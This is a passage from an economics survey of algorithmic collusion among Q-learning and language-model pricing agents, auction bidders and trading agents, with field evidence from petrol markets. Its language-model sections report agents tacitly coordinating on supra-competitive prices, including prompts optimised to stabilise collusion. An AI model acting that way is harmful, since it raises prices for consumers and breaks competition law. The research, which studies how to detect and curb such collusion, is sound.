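The last column shows two million rounds divided by the number of entries in each agent's table. With 200 prices, the agents can't have updated most entries even once. The pairs also became almost identical, with a standard deviation below 0.003 at 100 and 200 prices, which suggests they were still following their starting tables. Calvano and colleagues fill those tables with the profits an agent would earn against a rival that prices at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, which is 0.23 on the index. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same starting values, the agents on the finest grids had barely learned, and their results are little evidence about punishment.

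Calvano and colleagues found a much smaller decline when they trained agents until their policies stabilised. With 100 prices, the profit gain was still 70 per cent. If both firms charged the price implied by an index of 0.24, their profit gain would be only about 37 per cent, so the difference between the two measures does not explain the gap.

### Agents that meet after training

Collusion mostly collapses when trained agents meet new partners. The table compares the three earlier experiments with one by Luo and colleagues. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the price-based index, and the other studies measure profit.

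| Study | Learning after the change of partner | With training partner | With new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | 0.70–0.87 | About 0 on average |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Calvano and colleagues | On | 0.85 | About 0.20 at first, then most of the loss recovered |
| Luo and colleagues | On | Above 0.80 | 0.50–0.70 after up to 10,000 rounds |

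The initial falls in the second and third rows are more similar than they look. If both firms charged the average price implied by an index of 0.134, their profit gain would be about 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that Calvano and colleagues measured.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.138, so disagreement over price does not explain the collapse. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish a price cut quite differently. An agent may therefore misread a new partner's response and react in a way that leads both away from high prices.

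Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested agents against rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners. The collusion index fell by 72 per cent on average. Letting the frozen policies play for longer did not restore collusion, even with equal costs.

Despite these failures, the agents' punishments may have deterred their original partners. Many different punishments can support the same price, and a punishment that deters an agent's original partner may not deter other agents.

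Firms might do better if they chose their software with unfamiliar rivals in mind. Luo and colleagues model this choice as a game in which each firm picks one of ten combinations of pretrained policy type and learning rate. The chosen agents then play for up to 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. The researchers look for choices that neither firm would want to change.

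When both firms had a unit cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose a high learning rate of 0.5 and policies that had colluded in training but were open to exploitation, and their profit gain reached about 70 per cent. In another equilibrium, the firms randomised among three options and the gain was about 50 per cent. Recovery was probably faster than in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues because the learning rate was 0.5 rather than 0.15, and because Luo and colleagues rescaled the agents' tables to start with optimistic values. When Luo and colleagues allowed more pessimistic starting values, firms preferred policies that were harder to exploit, and collusion fell.

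Unequal costs had a larger effect. With unit costs of 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost firm mostly chose policies that had colluded little in training, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 76 per cent with a much larger cost difference, but their agents trained together with identical settings. Separately trained agents that did no further learning could earn less than they would at competitive prices. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between pretrained policies, and suggest that realistic collusion may not depend on them.

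## Language-model agents that are told how patient to be

A firm can also delegate pricing to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by describing the task in a written prompt. The model needs no training in the market because it has already learned from a large amount of text, including textbook accounts of competition and price wars. It has no table of values to update, and so no learning rate α, exploration rate ε or built-in discount factor δ. It learns only from the record of past rounds in its prompt, and it chooses when to experiment. The firm states in the prompt how patient the model should be, and the model may or may not follow that instruction.

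Q-learners mostly stop colluding when paired with agents they did not train with. Two language-model agents have never trained together in the market either, but in most experiments both run on the same model, so they start with the same knowledge and habits.

### Patient, myopic and mixed pairs

Keppo and colleagues tested language models in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price when the discount factor δ is at least 0.39. In each round, the prompt gives the agent its unit cost, its discount factor, the plan it wrote in the previous round and up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise discounted profit, but no demand formula or suggested strategy. A run ends when the sellers' prices have stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after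 1,000 rounds.

Most of the experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model released in January 2025. It can solve simpler versions of the problem. Given the demand formula for a single round between two sellers, it came within 5 per cent of the correct price in 88 of 100 answers. The researchers ran each condition ten times with this model and five times with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table shows average prices and, in brackets, their difference from the static Nash price of 1.47.

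| Pair | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| Both myopic (δ = 0) | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |

With the DeepSeek model, the first two rows agree with the grim-trigger constraint, but they don't show at what δ the agents' behaviour changes. A δ of 0 is too low to sustain any price above the static Nash level, and 0.95 is far above the 0.26 needed for a price of 1.80. Agents whose behaviour changed at 0.1 or at 0.9 would have produced the same two results. Keppo and colleagues describe outcomes as varying monotonically with δ but report prices only for these two values.

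The mixed pair is harder to explain. Both firms have to satisfy the constraint, so a single myopic agent should bring prices down to the static Nash level. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60.

A patient seller can gain from charging a high price without threatening anyone, provided its rival raises its price in response. Suppose the myopic seller always charges the most profitable price against its rival's last price. The demand formula then implies that a seller with δ = 0.95 does best by holding its price at about 1.62, and the myopic seller responds by charging 1.54. Their average price is 7 per cent above the static Nash level, so this kind of price leadership could account for most of the 10 per cent that Keppo and colleagues measured. The myopic agent in their example charged slightly more than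 its most profitable response, but this reduced its profit by only about 1 per cent.

When the agents have unequal data, their prices may not depend on a threat either. The agent that could not see its rival's prices chose 1.60 early and kept it. Its rival tried to lead prices higher, then settled at 1.55, close to the most profitable reply to 1.60, which was 1.53. Keppo and colleagues compare this condition to a low chance of detecting price cuts, which raises the threshold, and the lower prices fit that prediction. However, the agent that could not see prices could still have noticed a price cut from the fall in its own sales.

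GPT-5-mini's prices also rise with patience, but they are hard to reconcile with maximising profit. Two patient agents charged far more than the monopoly price of 1.925. If both charge 2.31, their profit gain is only 14 per cent, compared with 91 per cent at 1.80. Two myopic agents charged barely more than their unit cost of 1, when either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about 1.33. In the mixed pair, if both charged 2.00, the myopic agent could have earned 31 per cent more by cutting its price to 1.69. Telling a model that its discount factor is 0 therefore doesn't ensure that it maximises current profit, as the theory assumes it will.

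### More sellers and other opponents

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they measure all three against the static Nash price for two sellers, and the static Nash price falls as sellers are added. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives a static Nash price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00 for three sellers. The benchmarks for four and five sellers in the table are calculated from the demand formula.

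| Sellers | Grim-trigger threshold | Static Nash price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Price-based index | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 | not within 1,000 |

Measured this way, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and five ended about 15 per cent above their competitive level. The figure for five is based on the lowest of their prices in the final round, so their average was probably higher. The constraint doesn't predict this pattern, because a δ of 0.95 is well above all four thresholds. It also doesn't explain why three sellers would collude more successfully than two. The three may have been helped by having a round number as their monopoly price, which is easy for several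 agents to choose independently.

Replacing one model with a smaller one had less effect than adding a seller. When the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.78, although the pair took 458 rounds to converge. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually adjusted its price to match.

Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented stable collusion. They first trained the Q-learner against another Q-learner, then paired it with the language model. Final prices were 2 per cent above the static Nash level when the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 8 per cent above when it kept learning, and no run converged. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agent cannot interpret each other's signals, but poor training could also explain the result. With their published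 setting of β = 0.004, exploration fades so quickly that a Q-learner makes only about 250 random choices in total, a thousandth of the number under the common setting of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Prompt wording and price wars

Small changes in wording can matter even when the payoffs and the stated goal stay the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 in the same market. They told every agent to maximise long-run profit and then added one of two instructions. One was not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each wording.

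Both wordings produced prices above the static Nash level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second wording. They were substantially higher with the first, bringing total profits close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked new agents whether undercutting usually sells more, agents with either wording answered yes all 20 times, so the extra information about sales did not cause the difference.

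The first wording also led agents to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round of each market, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its other notes. The agent's price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. A plan to undercut lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both cases, so the opposite effects suggest that the plan's content affects prices.

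Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that an expected punishment raises prices, as the grim-trigger argument requires. But the researchers changed the agents' plans only in rounds 2 to 13, so the test doesn't show what sustains prices later. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mention a price war. An agent may also predict retaliation because its training text describes price wars, whether or not its rival would retaliate.

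Agents responded only weakly to each other's price changes. With the first wording, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 on average, and this response shrank by roughly half each round. If both firms are charging 1.80, a firm that cuts to 1.70 for one round gains about 0.029 in profit. The other firm's response would cost it only about 0.011 over all later rounds, which is too little to deter the cut. However, this estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a larger or longer cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

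*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from August 2025. The first wording again produced higher prices, but this time the average price under the second was below the static Nash level. Agents reacted more strongly to their rival's last price under the second wording, which produced the lower prices. In the GPT-4 runs, stronger reactions had come with higher prices, so the size of the reaction isn't a reliable sign of what keeps prices high.

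In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested the first wording with GPT-5.2. The agents charged 1.79 on average, but their profit gain was only 43 per cent. Two firms that both charged 1.79 would have gained about 90 per cent, so many of these agents must have charged different prices from their rivals or missed the most profitable price.

### Whether models respond to the discount factor

An early experiment found almost no response to δ. In a 2023 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 model) play the same twelve prisoner's dilemmas as their Q-learners. They told the model the payoffs and the probability that the game would continue, and simulated 250 pairs in each game for ten rounds. The model cooperated between 75 and 82 per cent of the time in every game. In the one game outside the grim-trigger region, it cooperated 76 per cent of the time, compared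 with 8 per cent for people and zero for Q-learners. The grim-trigger condition therefore failed to predict even where this model would not cooperate.

Fish and colleagues tried to make agents less patient by adding to their second wording that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs, almost the same as the 1.689 without the addition. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans, and Fish and colleagues speculate that any discussion of the future may have drawn attention to it. The result doesn't contradict the constraint, because a firm with any δ below 1 prefers earlier profit. A firm with δ = 0.9, for example, would fit the instruction and could still sustain the monopoly price.

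More recent results conflict. *CoopEval* (2026) finds that repetition encourages cooperation among language models about equally whatever the probability of another round, and cites two earlier studies of the prisoner's dilemma with the same result. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) instead finds that cooperation increases with δ for most models, especially reasoning models. Its agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help others, and learn through gossip how others have behaved, so a third party can punish selfishness. The experiments used δ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, which can show a trend but locate any boundary only roughly.

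A more precise test would use several discount factors on each side of a known threshold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates thresholds for several games that could be used this way. In one, a seller earns 3 in every round by supplying good products, or 4 once by supplying a bad one, after which the buyer never returns. Supplying good products is at least as profitable if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, so the threshold is 0.25. In the pricing market, an equivalent test would give agents discount factors between about 0.1 and 0.5. Keppo and colleagues compared patient and myopic sellers using two models from 2025, and newer models may follow instructions about patience differently.

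### Optimised prompts and attempts to lower prices

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model rather than a person revised the prompts. It studied the results of several two-seller markets and rewrote the agents' shared instructions three times. Prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly benchmark, although total profit did not change significantly. The improved coordination carried over to markets with different demand. The rewritten instructions contain general advice, such as keeping price differences stable. Both agents always received the same text, so the result doesn't show how an agent would fare against a rival whose prompt had been optimised separately.

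Garra tested three interventions meant to reduce prices, with seven runs for each combination of wording and intervention. The first warned the agents in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second deducted expected damages from profits when prices stayed above the static Nash level, without telling the agents why. The third added a seller that chose random prices around the two-seller Nash price. The table gives the price-based index, using adjusted benchmarks for the market with the extra seller.

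| Intervention | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The damages reduce the profit from charging a high price, which should raise the discount factor needed to sustain that price. But the agents saw only their reduced profits, so they could have lowered their prices through trial and error, without considering future punishment.

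A direct instruction to avoid collusion affected GPT-5-mini much more than the warning affected DeepSeek-V3.1. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the static Nash price and just above cost. The instruction didn't change the payoffs or the stated δ of 0.95, so the grim-trigger condition held equally well with or without it.

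## Bidding agents, trading agents and pricing software in use

Learning software also bids for online advertising space, trades securities and sets petrol prices. Bidders collude by bidding low, and traders by placing smaller orders than they would under competition. The grim-trigger condition applies in these markets too, because an agent that stops colluding profits at once and its rivals can retaliate later.

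### Learning bidders in two kinds of auction

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning agents bidding in a million successive auctions. Each agent values the item at 1 and chooses from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. The higher bidder wins, with ties broken at random. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. If the agents met only once, the competitive outcome in both formats would be for both to bid 0.95, giving the auctioneer almost all the value.

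If both always bid 0.05 instead, each earns an average of R = 0.475 per auction, compared with P = 0.025 when both bid 0.95. An agent that raises its bid to 0.10 wins for certain and earns T = 0.90 in a first-price auction, where it pays 0.10, or T = 0.95 in a second-price auction, where it pays 0.05. The grim-trigger thresholds are therefore 0.425/0.875 = 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.475/0.925 = 0.51 in the second-price auction.

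The agents could also take turns winning. This requires very little patience in a second-price auction, because the agent whose turn it is can bid 0.95 to deter its rival and still pay only 0.05.

| | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for both bidding 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Threshold for taking turns to win | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Average revenue with Q-learners | 0.24 | 0.95 |

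The agents' discount factor of 0.99 was far above all four thresholds, but they colluded only in the first-price auction. The constraint does not explain such a large difference, and the thresholds for taking turns suggest that collusion should be easier in the second-price auction. The agents also had no memory, so they could not have punished a higher bid in either format.

In the first-price auction, adding a third bidder made collusion harder at δ = 0.99, but raising δ to 0.999 restored it. Both values are well above the grim-trigger threshold for three bidders, which is about 0.66. The discount factor mattered even though no agent could threaten another, as with the memoryless Q-learners that Xu and Zhao studied.

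### Why the payment rule matters

Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each earns 0.35 on average. One discovers that a bid of 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. Its rival earns nothing and tries other bids until it also settles on 0.35. Each then earns 0.325. Their estimates for 0.30 may still reflect the time when that bid paid better, so both eventually try it again. This form of spontaneous coupling keeps bids moving among several low levels.

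In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it does best by bidding only one step above its rival, and bids can come back down. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the same however far it outbids its rival, so it has no reason to lower its bid. Bids therefore tend to rise until both agents reach 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the difference between the formats. One was that bidding 0.95 might be easier to learn in a second-price auction, where it is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rival does. But agents still bid competitively when the winner paid mostly the loser's bid and a small part of its own, a rule that removes this advantage. The difference between the formats also remained largely unchanged when agents could experiment only with neighbouring bids, so the first-price agents were not simply failing to find the few higher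 bids that would have been profitable. Agents that started with low bids in a second-price auction returned to competition if they explored enough. When the researchers built in a push towards lower bids, bids fell below the competitive level in both formats.

Announcing the winning bid removed most of the collusion in the first-price auction. An agent that knows this bid can update its estimates for every bid it could have made, as some of Asker and colleagues' pricing agents did. After losing to a bid of 0.35, it learns that 0.30 would now earn nothing, so it has no reason to return to that bid. Bids rose to about 0.90, which *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) identifies as another static equilibrium of this auction. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format. Banchio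 and Skrzypacz warn that agents with memory could instead use the information to monitor each other and collude.

The difference between the formats also depends on the learning algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* shows that the collusive result relies on the agents' starting estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz set these at 100, above the 95 that an agent could earn by winning every auction at the lowest price. In the baseline experiment of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the format made almost no difference to revenue among Q-learners. Second-price auctions earned more with bandit algorithms that take account of circumstances, while first-price auctions earned more with pacing algorithms, which adjust bids to control spending. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) concludes that learning agents cannot collude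 if they avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever rivals do.

Collusion in bids does not always raise consumer prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies Q-learning sellers that set both prices and bids for advertising positions. Sellers that keep their bids low save on advertising, and in some markets their prices end up below the competitive level.

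### Two routes to collusion in securities trading

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, find that trading agents can collude with or without a threat of punishment. In their model, a few speculators know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so each speculator's order reduces the others' profits. They earn most if they all keep their orders small.

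Speculators see the market price but not each other's orders. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, also move the price. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding unsold assets against the cost of pricing them inaccurately.

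With many information-insensitive investors, the market closely resembles one in which two firms choose how much to sell. If the speculators could see each other's orders, the profits from competing, colluding and deviating would be in the ratio 1/9 to 1/8 to 9/64. The grim-trigger threshold would be

(9/64 − 1/8)/(9/64 − 1/9) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53

Speculators have more to gain from deviating when the asset's value is far from average. Allowing for the most extreme values in the simulations raises the threshold to about 0.78, still below the agents' discount factor of 0.95. The amount of noise doesn't affect this calculation, because it assumes that speculators can see every deviation.

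When speculators see only prices, they can use a price trigger, a strategy Green and Porter proposed in 1984. Each speculator trades cautiously until the price moves suspiciously far, then trades aggressively for a time. Dou and colleagues prove that this can sustain collusion only if noise is low enough and information-insensitive investors are important enough. Otherwise, speculators can infer too little about each other's orders from the price.

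They then replaced the speculators with Q-learners that remembered the previous price and asset value. With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, two agents achieved a profit gain of about 0.75, and nearly all of the 1,000 runs showed price-trigger behaviour. A very small disturbance to the price caused no reaction on average. Three larger disturbances caused similarly aggressive trading in the next period, although the largest was six times the size of the smallest. When the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively, both agents did so in the following period and lost money.

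Removing the previous price from the agents' memory reduced the profit gain to zero. This is stronger evidence for the threat of punishment than the price reactions alone, because the agents needed that price to punish. Dou and colleagues call the agents' strategies only an approximate equilibrium, since they found no profitable small deviation but the strategies were not fully subgame perfect. The best-response calculations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show why a broader search for deviations can matter.

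With high noise, the agents did not react when one of them traded aggressively, but they still colluded because of a bias in how they learned. An aggressive order loses a lot of money if noise traders happen to trade in the same direction, because the price moves further against it. The agent then lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain has a less lasting effect, because the agent repeats the order and corrects its overestimate. Aggressive orders are the most exposed to noise, so the agents gradually abandon them and all benefit from trading less aggressively.

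The same bias produced collusion when information-insensitive investors were scarce, whatever the level of noise. The market maker then focuses on setting an accurate price, so speculators must trade cautiously to protect their information. As a result, prices reveal little about each speculator's orders.

| | Price-trigger collusion | Collusion from biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Low noise and many information-insensitive investors | High noise, or few information-insensitive investors |
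| Effect of more noise | Lowers the profit gain | Raises the profit gain |
| Effect of more speculators | Lowers the profit gain, from four speculators upwards | Lowers the profit gain |
| Effect of a higher δ | Raises the profit gain | Little effect |
| Response to an aggressive trade | Both trade aggressively | None |

The price-trigger agents follow the logic of repeated-game theory, and their profits rise with patience. The agents with biased learning collude even where, according to the theory, no price trigger can work. Profits alone would not distinguish the two types, because with many information-insensitive investors, each speculator earned about 54 per period at both low and high noise, compared with roughly 49 under competition.

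The agents trained together for between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading software in simulated markets before using it. If competing funds do this separately, their agents will first meet after training, and collusion among pricing agents mostly collapsed in that situation.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

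In the 2021 version, Assad and colleagues looked for breaks in how often a station changed its price, the average size of those changes and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. Most such breaks occurred in mid-2017. A later version used four measures, keeping the frequency of price changes and the speed of response and adding responses to crude oil prices and the weather, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

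Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether an individual station would. This isolates the effect of adoption only if a brand's decision is unrelated to unobserved conditions at each station.

The estimates changed as the work developed. The last row comes from a notice by MSI (2024) for a webinar by Ershov.

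| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all local rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 working paper | About 30% | About 9% | About 38% (two stations) |
| 2023 summary | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| 2024 webinar notice | Not given | Not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

In the 2021 version, margins did not change when only one of two local stations adopted the software, and they did not change significantly at stations without a local competitor. The software therefore seems to have raised margins by affecting competition, not just by predicting demand or costs better.

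Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the software needed to learn tacit collusion. A year of hourly price changes would provide 8,760 rounds, and simulated Q-learners usually need far more. However, Clark and Ershov report that commercial software first trains on historical data, which could shorten the learning time.

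When both stations had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match a cut has less reason to make one, and the grim-trigger argument requires this kind of deterrent.

However, the constraint probably held before the software arrived, because ordinary interest rates put two firms far above the threshold. At 5 per cent a year, the effective discount factor is about 0.999 even if a rival takes a week to respond. Faster responses barely change this figure, so they alone cannot explain a 30 or 40 per cent rise in margins. The software may instead have helped stations reach a collusive equilibrium that was already possible.

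Brown and MacKay offer another explanation in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. In their model, firms that can change prices quickly commit themselves to responding to their rivals, which can raise prices without traditional collusive strategies. Prices can rise for everyone even if only one firm has the faster technology. The German finding that margins stayed the same when only one station adopted pricing software doesn't fit that result, but the model also predicts higher prices when all firms use fast algorithms.

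### Petrol prices in other countries

By contrast, Friberg (2025) reports in *Pricing Algorithms* that the handful of Swedish petrol stations that use AI have somewhat lower margins on average than without it. With so few adopters, most AI stations probably compete with stations that don't use it, and the German study also found no increase in margins in that situation.

Simpler software that follows fixed rules is common in Sweden, and three of the four major chains buy it from outside suppliers. Where a station has only one nearby competitor, pricing algorithms respond to price cuts faster than people do. Matching price cuts quickly is therefore not enough to show that software has learned to punish.

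The economics department of Brazil's competition authority compared prices at fuel stations that used Aprix's software with prices at other stations. According to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026), the department found a modest price increase and a risk of coordination but did not establish that a cartel existed. It warned that other factors could explain the higher average prices at stations that used the software.

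Stations that buy from the same supplier may not be using independently trained agents. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* describes a California lawsuit alleging that competing petrol stations use a program, Kalibrate Fuel Pricing, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. If that is correct, the supplier could coordinate prices without any of the programs learning to collude. The same uncertainty applies to the German study, in which Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot see whether rivals adopted the same algorithm.

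### Why field data cannot yet test the constraint

A researcher needs to know the software's discount factor to compare a market with the grim-trigger threshold. Suppliers reveal little about how their products work, and some products may not have a discount factor. The owner's patience is a poor substitute for the software's discount factor, because a patient firm may do best with an impatient agent, as in the simulations by Carissimo and colleagues.

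The software's learning rate, exploration and memory are also unknown, and these settings can determine whether Q-learners cooperate in the same game. A market with low margins could therefore satisfy the constraint easily even though its agents never learned to collude. Where margins are high, the agents could have stopped exploring before they discovered that undercutting was profitable.

The payoffs are easier to estimate, because researchers can observe margins and use sales data to estimate how many customers a price cut would attract. This would give approximate values for T, R and P, and therefore for the threshold, but researchers would still need to know the software's δ to tell whether it was above or below that threshold.

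Observed prices also do not show how rivals would respond to a deviation. If the threat of punishment works perfectly, no station undercuts and the punishment never occurs. When researchers do see a station cut its price, the cause may be lower costs or weaker demand, and a rival may cut its price for the same reason rather than to punish the first.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulations before firms use it, and flag programs that respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy. Researchers could choose the deviation themselves in such tests, but they would also need to calculate the most profitable response to the software, because tests on frozen policies have shown that a program can retaliate against a single price cut without deterring a longer one.
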